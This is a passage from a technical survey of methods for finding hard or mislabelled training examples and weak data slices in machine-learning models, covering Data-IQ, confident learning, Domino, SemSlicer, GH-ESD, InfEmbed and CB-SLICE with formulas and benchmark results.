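*Data-IQ* (Seedat, Crabbé and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea to medical tables and changed one of the two measures. It objected that σ, the spread in a label's probability across epochs, can miss ambiguous examples. If the probability is 0.5 after every epoch, σ is zero even though the model consistently favors neither class.

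Data-IQ uses the average of p(1 − p) instead. This quantity is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and it falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. It is related to the spread by an identity:

μ(1 − μ) = (1/E) Σ (p_e − μ)² + (1/E) Σ p_e(1 − p_e)

The left side is the total variance of a variable that equals one when a class drawn from the model's probabilities matches the label, and zero otherwise. The squared spread measures how much the prediction changes as the model's parameters change, and the researchers identify it with epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty of the model. The averaged p(1 − p) measures how uncertain the prediction is at each moment, and they identify it with aleatoric uncertainty, or noise in the data.

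| Probability of the label | μ | σ² | Average p(1 − p) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.004 | 0.086 | 0.090 |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.3, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.052 | 0.198 | 0.250 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The difference matters most in short training runs. In an appendix to *Data-IQ*, the networks for medical tables train for only about ten epochs to avoid overfitting. An easy example might rise through 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95, which gives it a spread of 0.18, while an example stuck at 0.5 has none. The appendix reports this reversal in the paper's own data, where the spread gave the expected map only when the network was allowed to overfit.

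By default, Data-IQ classifies an example as easy or hard only if its averaged p(1 − p) is below the median for the training set. Such an example is easy if μ is at least 0.75 and hard if μ is at most 0.25. Data-IQ labels every other example ambiguous. This default makes at least half of any dataset ambiguous, however clean the data, so the share of ambiguous examples means little unless the user sets a fixed cut-off.

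The two measures also overlap heavily. If a probability hardly changes during training, the averaged p(1 − p) nearly equals μ(1 − μ), so the mean determines it. The researchers derive the bell shape of their plots from this relationship. In practice, a Data-IQ map is close to a ranking by mean probability, with the uncertain examples in the middle.

p(1 − p) also measures noise in the data only loosely. A model too simple for the task would predict probabilities near 0.5, and so give a high p(1 − p), on cases that a better model could decide. The hard group consists partly of severely ill patients who survived and mildly ill patients who died, and Seedat and colleagues attribute these outcomes to chance. The model assigns a high probability to the opposite outcome for these patients, so their p(1 − p) is low even though their outcomes are the noisiest.

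### Placing new patients on the map

Data-IQ cannot calculate the mean probability of the true label for a new patient, because the patient's outcome is not yet known. Instead, it compresses the training records with UMAP, a method that turns each record into a few numbers while keeping similar records close together. It compresses the new record in the same way, finds the nearest training record and assigns the new record to the same group. With a neural network, a user can look for the nearest record in the network's embeddings instead.

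This works for ambiguous patients, who cluster together. It does not separate hard patients from easy ones, because hard patients are scattered among easy patients with similar records. A new patient with mild disease looks like the many who survived, and nothing in the record identifies the few who died. A doctor can therefore use the method only to determine whether a new patient belongs to the ambiguous group.

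Seedat and colleagues tested Data-IQ on the prostate cancer data and on three other medical datasets: 6,882 Brazilian patients with Covid-19, 9,105 seriously ill hospital patients (Support) and 2,126 recordings of fetal heart rate. The task was to predict death in the first three and the state of the fetus in the last. The baseline models scored as follows:

| Dataset | Overall | Ambiguous | The rest |
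|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 0.837 | 0.740 | 0.935 |
| Covid-19 | 0.729 | 0.629 | 0.832 |
| Support | 0.734 | 0.621 | 0.858 |
| Fetal heart rate | 0.768 | 0.575 | 0.970 |

The overall scores lie almost midway between those of the two groups, as one would expect if the scores are accuracies and about half of the cases are ambiguous. If so, a hospital that rejected predictions for ambiguous prostate patients would raise accuracy from 84% to 94% while accepting about half of all predictions. It would still need to know whether rejecting the half with the lowest confidence scores works equally well, which the table does not show. In another test, a neural network's uncertainty estimates ranked patients sensibly overall, but within the ambiguous group, accuracy rose as the researchers included more uncertain patients.

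If the ambiguity comes from the data, focusing training on these patients should not help much. The researchers tested this with Group-DRO, a training method that minimises the error of the worst group. The ambiguous group's score rose by 0.004 or less on three datasets, but on the fetal data it rose from 0.575 to 0.701. The features had not changed, so at least some of the fetal ambiguity came from the model or its training. Adding informative features shrank the ambiguous group. Adding more patients with the same features sometimes enlarged it, because more patients then had similar records but different outcomes.

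Removing ambiguous patients from the training data also improved predictions when the researchers trained on American patients and tested on British ones, or the reverse. But in *Dataset Cartography*, ambiguous examples were the most useful for OOD accuracy. Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of "ambiguous". In *Dataset Cartography*, it describes a sentence pair whose probability swings between epochs, which the model may still be learning. In the patient study, it describes a patient whose probability stays near 0.5, from whom the model may have nothing more to learn. Anyone who deletes "ambiguous" data needs to know which measure produced the label.

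To test stability, the researchers trained a neural network and three kinds of boosted decision trees to similar accuracy on each dataset. They then compared how the models ranked the examples, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation for Data-IQ was between 0.84 and 0.85 on three datasets and 0.72 on the fetal data, compared with between 0.44 and 0.53 for the spread. This is strong evidence that Data-IQ's ranking depends less on the choice of model than the spread's does, but it doesn't show that the ranking is right, since four models can all learn the same shortcut or wrong label.

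### How wrong labels distort a map

When Seedat and colleagues applied Data-IQ to film reviews, the hard group included reviews that praised a film but were labelled negative. Mislabelling like this distorts any map that relies on the labels, including one built from test errors.

Suppose a task has two classes, the model is right on a share a of the cases in a region, and a share e of the labels there are wrong at random. The measured accuracy is then

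a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If the model is right on 98% of the cases and 10% of the labels are wrong, the measured accuracy is 88.4%. A user might then reject good predictions in this region and send the cases to a person unnecessarily. If the model has learned the labellers' mistakes, the measured accuracy is too high. A model that reproduces every wrong label would score 100% in the same region, although it is right on only 90% of the cases.

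In MURA, the labels marked only 60% of the degenerative joint cases as abnormal, and errors like these might affect a training map. A model that could not distinguish the cases the labellers had missed from the others would do best to give every degenerative joint case a probability of about 0.6 of being labelled abnormal. Their p(1 − p) would be 0.24, close to the maximum, even if a radiologist found the films easy to read. Data-IQ would then classify these cases as ambiguous and suggest looking for better features, when the remedy is to correct the labels.

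Confident learning is a method for finding such labels. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, estimate how often each class carries the label of each other class and use the estimate to pick out suspects. The procedure has six steps:

1. Split the data into parts. For each part, train a model on all the others and predict the classes of the part left out. No example then gets its prediction from a model that could have memorised its label.
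2. For each class j, calculate a threshold t_j, the average probability of class j among the examples labelled j.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches the threshold. If there are several, choose the most probable. If there are none, leave the example out.
4. Count the results in a table, where C(i, j) is the number of examples labelled i for which step 3 chose class j.
5. Scale each row of the table so that it adds up to the number of examples labelled i, and divide everything by the size of the dataset. The result estimates the joint distribution of given and true labels.
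6. For each pair of different classes, flag as many examples as the estimate predicts. Start with those whose probability for j exceeds their probability for i by the most.

Suppose a model sorts photographs of cats and dogs, with thresholds of 0.7 for cats and 0.9 for dogs. A photograph labelled "dog" with a cat probability of 0.75 counts as a cat. A photograph labelled "cat" with a dog probability of 0.8 counts as neither, although the model rates "dog" as more likely, because this model gives high dog probabilities so readily that 0.8 is weak evidence. If 72 of 100 photographs labelled "dog" count as dogs, 8 as cats and 20 as neither, scaling the 72 and 8 to total 100 gives 90 and 10. The method then flags the ten photographs labelled "dog" with the highest cat probabilities.

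The estimate assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. The labels in MURA may well violate this assumption, because they are probably least accurate for mild cases. Such errors cluster in particular regions, where they distort a map most.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag likely label errors in the test sets of ten well-known datasets, then asked people to check the flagged examples. They estimate that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels are wrong. The true rate could be higher because nobody checked the examples that weren't flagged.

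If 3.3% of test labels are wrong, spread at random, a model that is right on 9,800 of 10,000 cases would have about 323 correct predictions counted as errors, compared with 200 real errors. A search for weak regions would then turn up mostly bad labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller found that correcting the labels left the ranking of models unchanged, but label errors that affect all models alike can preserve that ranking while making one region look much worse than another.

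The flags can also be wrong. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared confident learning's output on CIFAR-10 with labels many people had given to the same images. The suspected errors did not match the errors people recognised. An image that is hard for a model can be obvious to a person, so a flag is a reason to inspect the label before changing it.

### Whether hardness scores agree

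Mean probability is only one of many scores that rank training examples from easy to hard. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, compared 13 of them. Several work quite differently:

| Score | What it measures for each training example | Hard examples have |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability (Data-IQ, data maps) | average probability of the label over training | low values |
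| Area under the margin | average gap between the label's raw output and the largest other output | low values |
| Forgetting | how often a right answer turns wrong during training | high values |
| Gradient norm | how strongly the example pulls on the model's parameters | high values |
| Prototypicality | distance from the centre of the class in an embedding | high values |

The researchers introduced three broad kinds of hardness into clean data, so they knew which examples the scores should find. They gave some examples wrong labels. They made others out-of-distribution (OOD) by adding noise, changing the texture or inserting images from an unrelated dataset. They imitated rare but valid examples, which they call atypical, by shifting an image partly out of the frame or enlarging it. They ran more than 14,000 combinations of score, hardness type, dataset, model and random seed, mainly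 on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits.

Scores based on the model's outputs during training, such as mean probability and the area under the margin, consistently did best. Differences between closely related scores were not statistically significant. All scores did worse when a large share of the data was hard, because the hard examples then no longer stood out.

How well the scores found hard examples depended heavily on the type of hardness. Random labels and images from an unrelated dataset were the easiest to find. Mislabelling that depended on the image, such as a 1 labelled as a 7, was harder to find, and so were atypical examples. Of these types, atypical examples are the closest to a weak region in ID data, so the scores were less effective on the examples most relevant to such a map. Even this result is only approximate evidence about ID data, because the handwritten digits are centred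 in their images and a digit cut off at the edge arguably comes from a different distribution.

Users cannot determine from any of the scores which kind of hardness a dataset contains, and each kind requires a different response. A wrong label needs correction, an OOD image may need deleting, and an atypical example is a reason to collect more like it. Deleting everything with a low score would remove the rare cases that are most important for the model to learn.

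The benchmark also can't settle the comparison between Data-IQ and data maps, because it scores both by the mean probability they share and leaves out the averaged p(1 − p) and the spread. In its stability tests, however, scores based on outputs or distances gave similar rankings across random seeds, across a small and a larger image network, and after 10 or 20 epochs. Swayamdipta and colleagues had also found correlations of at least 0.75 between seeds for their maps. Since the mean probability is stable and largely determines p(1 − p), it probably accounts for much of Data-IQ's advantage over the spread.

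*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) extends the question to large language models. It measured how many training steps models needed to learn each of 300 examples from a dataset of preferred and rejected answers. The models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters and differed in how far they had already been trained. They learned the examples in a consistent order over ten runs with different samples of training data. The researchers conclude that one can discuss difficult examples without debating definitions of difficulty. The 2024 benchmark suggests otherwise, since every model may learn an example late simply because its label is wrong.

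Measuring difficulty is less certain when a language model writes its own answers. A classifier outputs the probability of a label directly, but researchers usually estimate how often a language model solves a problem by sampling several answers. If a model solves a problem 3% of the time, there is about a 38% chance that 32 attempts will all fail and the problem will look impossible. With 128 attempts, the chance falls to 2%.

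*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tested how much of the disagreement between training runs comes from this kind of chance. It studied difficulty labels for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. It compared sets of problems by Jaccard similarity, the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in at least one. With 32 samples, the similarity was 0.751 between models trained from different seeds and 0.798 between two evaluations of the same model. Subtracting each from 1 gives disagreements of 0.249 and 0.202, so sampling alone reproduced 81% of the disagreement between training runs.

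With 128 samples, the disagreement fell to 0.123 between two evaluations of the same model and 0.166 between seeds, although this result comes from a single pair of seeds. So difficulty was more stable across training runs than the raw comparison suggested, but many individual labels were unreliable. Before marking problems as beyond a model, a user should evaluate the model twice and check how many problems get that mark both times.

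### Limits for a new input

A stable map of the training data still describes a new input only through its neighbours. Data-IQ's rule uses the nearest training record, however far away it is, so even an OOD input receives a group. If that neighbour is not ambiguous, the user may trust a prediction for a case unlike anything in the training data. The rule needs a distance limit or a separate OOD detector to prevent this.

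The easy region can also contain examples that the model classifies using shortcuts. If a network learned to identify collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them, a map would mark the treated cases as easy. Consistently mislabelled examples also appear easy, because a model can learn wrong labels as easily as correct ones. Confident learning would not detect these errors, since a model trained on the rest of the data would predict the same wrong class.

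The map also doesn't give an error rate for each group. Cut-offs such as the median depend on the training set, and the map is based on examples the model has already seen. To measure how often the model is right on new inputs in a region, someone has to collect fresh cases from that region, check their labels and count the model's errors.

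## Finding groups of image errors by clustering

To count a model's errors by region, one first needs to know which regions to look at. In a table, a program can try rules built from the columns, such as "age over 70". Images have no such columns, so the radiologist in the chest-drain case had to find the weak group by eye.

Slice discovery automates this search. A program takes a trained model and labelled images the model has not seen, and looks for groups of images that have something in common and that the model often gets wrong. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presented a method that later researchers use as a baseline. The paper assumes that the training, validation and test images all come from one distribution, so the errors that Domino groups are ID errors.

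### How Domino finds and names a cluster

Domino works in three steps:

1. Turn each image into an embedding with a network that has learned from images and text together, so that a photograph and a sentence describing it get similar embeddings. For everyday photographs, the researchers used CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts. For chest X-rays and EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity), they trained similar networks on the recordings and the doctors' reports.
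2. Sort the images into clusters with a mixture model that looks at the embedding, the true label and the model's prediction together. Keep the clusters in which labels and predictions differ most.
3. Compare each of these clusters with a long list of phrases and name it after the closest one.

The mixture model assumes that every image belongs to one of several clusters. Each cluster S_j has its own bell-shaped distribution of embeddings, its own probabilities for the true labels and its own probabilities for the predictions. Domino chooses all of these to maximise

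ℓ = Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) · P(z_i | S_j) · P(y_i | S_j)^γ · P(ŷ_i | S_j)^γ

where z_i is the embedding of image i, y_i its label and ŷ_i the model's prediction. The fitting procedure, expectation-maximisation, alternates between two tasks. It estimates how probably each image belongs to each cluster, and then it recalculates the clusters from those estimates.

The constant γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with the embedding. If γ is zero, the clusters depend only on what the images look like. Eyuboglu and colleagues set it to 10. Suppose two clusters both contain collapsed lungs, and the network detects 10% of them in cluster A and 90% in cluster B. The prediction for a film on which the network missed the collapse fits A nine times better than B. Setting γ to 10 raises that factor to the tenth power, which is about 3.5 billion. But an embedding can have 128 numbers,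 and if each of them fitted B just 19% better than A, together they would outweigh the prediction. The researchers found that adding the model's loss to the embedding as one more number often failed, probably because the other numbers outweighed it.

Domino fits 25 clusters and ranks them by Σ_c |p̂_c − p_c|, where p_c is the share of the cluster's labels that belong to class c and p̂_c is the share of its predictions. If 90% of a cluster's X-rays show a collapsed lung and the network reports one in 10%, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, close to the maximum of 2. But errors in opposite directions cancel, so a cluster made up of equal numbers of cats mistaken for dogs and dogs mistaken for cats would score zero, although every prediction in it is wrong. Domino starts fitting from clusters that each hold mostly one combination of label and prediction, which makes such a mixture less likely.

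To name a cluster, Domino takes the cluster's average embedding and subtracts the average embedding of its most common class. It then picks the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result, and it can only choose from a given list of phrases. Without the subtraction, a cluster of birds photographed in a forest would probably be named "bird". For ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the phrases were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words in the English Wikipedia. For X-rays, they were passages from doctors' reports.

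Domino also cannot directly assign a new, unlabeled image to a cluster, because membership depends partly on the true label. To decide whether to trust the model's prediction for a new image, a user has to match the image to a cluster using the cluster's name, or using only the embedding and the prediction.

### A benchmark of 1,235 planted slices

Nobody has a full list of the weak slices of a real model, so Eyuboglu and colleagues planted some. They began with datasets that already had detailed annotations and altered the training data in one of three ways, which correspond to common causes of weak regions:

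- For a rare slice, they removed most examples of a subclass until it made up between 1% and 10% of its class.
- For a correlated slice, they selected images so that the label correlated with another attribute, with a strength between 0.2 and 0.8. The weak slice consists of the images in which the two disagree, such as collapsed lungs without drains.
- For a mislabelled slice, they gave wrong labels to between 1% and 30% of a subclass.

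They trained a separate network on each altered dataset and kept the result only if accuracy inside the slice was at least ten percentage points lower than outside. This left 1,235 settings:

| Data | Rare | Correlated | Mislabelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs and faces | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| EEGs | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

The main measure, precision-at-10, is the share of a cluster's ten best-fitting images that belong to the planted slice. Each planted slice's score comes from the cluster that matches it best. By this kind of measure, Domino found 36% of the planted slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%.

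Choosing the best cluster requires knowing the planted slice. A user who doesn't know it would have to look through all the clusters Domino returns, including those that match nothing. Domino's names for the clusters help only sometimes. For photographs, it ranked the right name or a synonym first for 35% of the rare slices, 41% of the correlated ones and 39% of the mislabelled ones. The right name was among the first ten for about half of the slices or slightly more.

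On correlated slices of photographs, Domino's mixture model did worse than a simple baseline that ignores the images and uses each cell of the confusion matrix as a cluster. The confusion matrix counts how often the model gives each prediction for each true label. If a network judges collapsed lungs purely by whether there is a drain, for example, every collapsed lung it misses has no drain, so the cell of missed cases contains only the planted slice. Correlated slices account for 706 of the benchmark's 1,235 settings (57%), so a large part of the benchmark may not need clustering.

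Correlated slices can also be easy to find by chance. If half of the images have the label and half have the attribute, a correlation of 0.2 means the two disagree in 40% of the images. Ten images picked at random would score about 0.4. With a correlation of 0.8, they would score about 0.1.

Domino's mixture model did much better than other methods where the slices were rare or mislabelled. On photographs, its average precision for these slices was 0.64, about twice that of the next-best method, George, which clusters each class separately. Rare slices were still harder to find than the others.

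Using text also helped less generally than the method's design suggests. With the trained networks on photographs, CLIP's embeddings did no better than those of BiT, a network trained only on images. Both beat the tested network's own embeddings by nearly 15 percentage points, but by much less on correlated slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues explain that a network is likely to represent internally an attribute it relies on. It may have no good representation of a rare kind of image it never learned to recognise. This is a reason to look for a model's weak regions with a different model's embeddings.

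CLIP did beat BiT, by 9 points, when the researchers replaced the trained networks with simulated predictions. They drew these at random, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.4 inside the slice and 0.75 outside. The simulation addresses a flaw in the main test, which is that a trained network may have weak slices that nobody planted, and a method gets no credit for finding them. The simulated errors outside the planted slice are random, so there is probably no other weak slice to find. However, the simulated errors also lack the patterns that a real network's errors have.

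### Whether people draw the right conclusion

A person looks at the images in a cluster, decides what they have in common and acts on it, for example by collecting more photographs of stop signs in snow. That effort is wasted if the model does just as well on stop signs in snow as on other stop signs. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) measured how often the model really does worse on the kind of image a person describes.

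They trained a small image network to recognise objects in COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, and chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they took four clusters from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four random batches of images in which the network had missed the object. PlaneSpot is a similar method that clusters the network's own embeddings together with its confidence. Fifteen students who knew some machine learning each looked at 12 of these 60 sets, without knowing which method had produced them. For each set, they saw 20 images and wrote a description of a group of images on which they thought the network did badly.

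This produced 180 hypotheses. To check each one, the researchers used CLIP to find images of the object that fitted the description, confirmed them by eye and measured the network's accuracy on up to 40 of them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if this accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the accuracy on a comparison sample of the same object. They dropped 44 hypotheses because they found fewer than 15 suitable images for each, which left 136.

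| Images shown | Correct hypotheses | Standard error | Images matching the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points | 8.8 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The standard errors may be too small, because they are about what one would calculate for independent answers, but three people described each set. This result is still better evidence for Domino than the benchmark, because nobody had planted the errors.

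The number of matching images barely correlated with whether a hypothesis was correct (0.06) or with the size of the accuracy gap (0.08). When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses about clusters from Domino and PlaneSpot. Earlier researchers had often judged a cluster by whether its images clearly shared a theme.

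Johnson and colleagues suspect that the tools pick out the errors within a group and leave out the correct predictions. Suppose a network detects 73% of all trains and also 73% of 400 trains photographed in snow, missing 108 of the snowy ones. Domino tends to put these 108 in a separate cluster because its formula gives the prediction a lot of weight. The 20 images displayed might then all show missed trains in snow. A user would reasonably conclude that snow is the problem, although the network does exactly as well in snow as elsewhere. The cluster's error rate depends on which images the tool selected, so it cannot be used to estimate the network's reliability in the region.

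People also drew different conclusions from the same images. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for a quarter of the clusters, such as one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the clusters, all three descriptions were different.

The check is approximate. CLIP tends to return clear, typical pictures, which are easier for the network. The network detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 images that CLIP ranked highest for "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli images. If it detected broccoli in 60% of the images that fitted a hypothesis, that hypothesis would count as correct when compared with the 88% but wrong when compared with the 58%. The researchers used the retrieved sample as the baseline because CLIP favours easy images both there and in the sample retrieved for the hypothesis. They tried other ways of retrieving and comparing images, and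 the main findings held each time. Small samples add uncertainty. With 15 images and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 12 points, so chance could move many hypotheses across the 20-point threshold.

### Testing a description on the whole group

A direct remedy is to find every case that fits the description, whether the model got it right or wrong, and measure the error rate on them. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) do this for text in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* and call it semantic data slicing. In their example, a developer sees that a program for detecting toxic comments has flagged several harmless comments about Muslims, and wants to know whether this is a general problem.

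The developer enters a criterion, here the word "Muslim". The tool, SemSlicer, uses a language model to turn it into a yes-or-no question. The developer can also have the tool add a few examples labelled by a stronger model. A language model then answers the question for every comment in the dataset. The comments that get a "yes" form the slice, and the developer tests the hypothesis by measuring the toxicity program's error rate on them. In the train example, the same procedure would return all 400 snowy photographs and show that 73% of the predictions for them were right.

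Developers seldom slice their data by meaning. Yang and colleagues examined 20 popular projects on a website for sharing model evaluations and found 17 slicing criteria, nearly all based on existing annotations or simple properties such as text length. Keyword search is a poor substitute for slicing by meaning because it misses relevant text that doesn't contain the keywords. For example, a search for "muslim" or "islam" misses a comment that proposes banning immigrants with religious ties to Saudi Arabia.

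The language model's labels contain errors too. If the model being tested is right on 60% of a slice and 90% of everything else, and a fifth of the texts labelled "yes" do not belong, the slice's measured accuracy is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 66%. The gap is smaller but still visible, which supports the researchers' view that a moderately accurate slice can still be useful. A vague criterion is harder to correct for. SemSlicer's results for "Muslim" included a comment about the Turkish government, which people could disagree about including. SemSlicer also needs someone to supply the hypothesis.

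Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, generate the hypotheses automatically and apply the same idea to individual objects in images. A language model first lists conditions that might make the task hard, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". It adds others based on captions of sample images. A model that handles both images and text then looks at each object and answers whether the condition holds. The method turns the model's raw outputs for "yes" and "no" into a score between 0 and 1:

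c = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

It scores both correct and incorrect detections, which removes the bias that Johnson and colleagues identified. It then tests whether errors become more frequent as the score rises among objects with a score above 0.5. It sorts these objects by score, fits a straight line in each overlapping window, and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope is above 0.2.

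This test could reject a real weak slice. For example, if a detector misses half of all bicycles lying on the ground, and each of them clearly fits the description, errors are common but do not rise with the score. The test could also accept a false slice, since the steepest of many slopes may be steep by chance. Zhang and colleagues tried a rank correlation with a correction for testing many hypotheses, and its F1 score was about the same as the slope's (0.78 against 0.77). Both beat a simple limit on the error rate by only a few percent.

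To evaluate GH-ESD, the researchers built a dataset from real errors that several object detectors made on about 12,000 images. Three computer vision researchers studied the errors and defined 21 slices for detection, such as bicycles partly hidden behind a person. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these slices and to another 21 for models that outline objects pixel by pixel. On the detection slices, GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best rival, HiBug2, which searches combinations of tags. For the top five objects, the difference almost disappeared (0.78 against 0.77) when HiBug2 used the same language model as GH-ESD. GH-ESD produced 102 candidates for a person to read, compared with HiBug2's 3,666.

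Most of the useful hypotheses came from the language model's general knowledge. Hypotheses from that source alone scored 0.62, while hypotheses from the dataset's captions alone scored 0.21. The method may therefore be better at confirming difficulties that experts would expect than at discovering ones specific to a dataset.

The researchers also used one slice to improve a detector. They retrained it with extra weight on bicycles partly hidden by people, and its average precision for all bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on bicycle images. They did not test extra weight on another set of difficult bicycles, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from this particular slice.

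### Grouping errors by their cause

Images that look alike can go wrong for different reasons, and each reason may call for a different repair. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, therefore group errors by the training examples behind them. Their method, InfEmbed, uses influence functions, which estimate how the model's loss on a test example would change if someone removed one training example and retrained the model:

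I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z′ is the training example and z the test example. The gradient ∇L describes how the loss on an example changes with the model's parameters, and H describes how sharply the loss curves around their current values. If the same training examples influence two test examples in the same way, InfEmbed treats the two predictions as having the same cause. A full list of influences on a test example would contain one number per training example, so the method compresses it to about 100 numbers. It then groups the test examples with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres.

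If only the network's last layer counts, and leaving H aside, the similarity between two examples is

(y − p)ᵀ(y′ − p′) · xᵀx′

where x is the last layer's embedding, p the predicted probabilities and y the label, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Suppose the classes are "collapsed" and "normal", and the network gives a collapsed lung the probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. Then y − p is (0.9, −0.9). The table shows the value of the first factor when another film joins this one:

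| Other film | y′ − p′ | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, also missed | (0.8, −0.8) | 1.44 |
| Collapsed lung, detected | (0.05, −0.05) | 0.09 |
| Normal lung, false alarm | (−0.9, 0.9) | −1.62 |

Two missed collapses with similar embeddings therefore tend to fall in the same cluster, while correct detections and false alarms go into other clusters. Domino needs users to tune the constant γ to achieve this. InfEmbed has no such constant, but it requires the training data and the model's gradients, whereas Domino needs only the predictions.

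Wang and colleagues ran both methods on Domino's 1,235 settings. The table gives precision-at-10:

| Data | Planted slice | Domino | InfEmbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | rare | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Photographs | correlated | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Photographs | mislabelled | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Chest X-rays | rare | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Chest X-rays | correlated | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Chest X-rays | mislabelled | 0.58 | 0.73 |
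| EEGs | rare | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| EEGs | correlated | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| EEGs | mislabelled | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The largest gains are on rare slices, where Domino was weakest. On SpotCheck, a benchmark of artificial images with planted weaknesses, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted weaknesses, PlaneSpot 85% and Domino 64%. But on average, 15% of the weaknesses InfEmbed reported were not real, about twice the rate of PlaneSpot and Domino.

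InfEmbed can also show which training examples caused the errors. On ImageNet, one cluster contained misclassified images of vine snakes and analogue clocks. The training images most harmful to these predictions all showed clock hands, which look rather like thin snakes. In another test, the researchers added a tag, a stripe or a blur to all training X-rays of one age group and left the test images unchanged. InfEmbed grouped the resulting errors, and about 80% of the most harmful training images had been altered in this way.

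Yet InfEmbed separates errors from correct predictions. The researchers applied it to a language model that sorts news stories into four topics and made 475 errors on 7,600 test stories. The model got only 3% of the 452 stories in nine clusters right, so these clusters held about 438 of the 475 errors. In one of them, the model had labelled 45 business stories as world news, perhaps because they mentioned a country. Its accuracy in this cluster was 0%, but that figure doesn't measure its accuracy on all business stories that mention a country.

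Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, look for causes inside the model. They use a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts attributes that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the class from these attributes alone. CB-SLICE takes the images that such a model misclassified and proceeds as follows:

1. For each concept, estimate how much the predicted class probabilities would change if the model became certain that the concept was present or absent. Keep the concepts with the largest effect for each class.
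2. Cluster the misclassified images by the model's predictions for these concepts. The fitting rewards clusters whose members share both the true and the predicted concepts.
3. Describe each cluster by the concepts that would most change an image's membership.

The score in the first step, for a concept that the model considers present with probability ĉ, is

T = (1 − ĉ) · KL(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉ · KL(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ)

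where ŷ is the original prediction, ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the predictions with the concept set to absent or present, and KL measures how far two probability distributions differ. If the model is nearly certain that a concept is present, ĉ is close to 1 and ŷ₁ is close to ŷ, so T is close to zero. The same happens when the model is certain and wrong. The filter therefore favours concepts about which the model is unsure and may pass over a confident mistake.

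The researchers compared CB-SLICE with Domino on four datasets with known weak slices. Waterbirds contains birds on matching and mismatching backgrounds, CelebA contains faces, MetaShift contains cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, and MNIST-Sum contains pairs of digits to add up. Purity is the share of a cluster's members that belong to the planted slice. The figures are for models that learned concepts and classes together:

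| Dataset | Domino, precision-at-10 | CB-SLICE, precision-at-10 | Domino, purity | CB-SLICE, purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| CelebA | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| MetaShift | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The comparison favours CB-SLICE because it clusters only misclassified images. A planted slice makes up a larger share of the errors than of all images, so even a random cluster of errors would be purer than a random cluster of all images. Konforti and colleagues think this probably explains CB-SLICE's advantage. The concepts also included the planted attributes. On Waterbirds, the model learned to predict the background, and on MNIST-Sum the researchers added a concept for the colour red, which they had used to create the bias. The test therefore shows that CB-SLICE can find a cause that somebody has already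 named and labelled.

The method's descriptions can be more precise than the planted slices. On Waterbirds, the researchers' model was right on about 80% of land birds in front of water, the group on which models are usually said to fail. In one cluster of failures, the model had wrongly predicted that the birds were medium-sized. About 94% of birds labelled medium-sized were water birds, as were practically all of those in front of a lake. The wrong size and the background together pushed the model towards "water bird".

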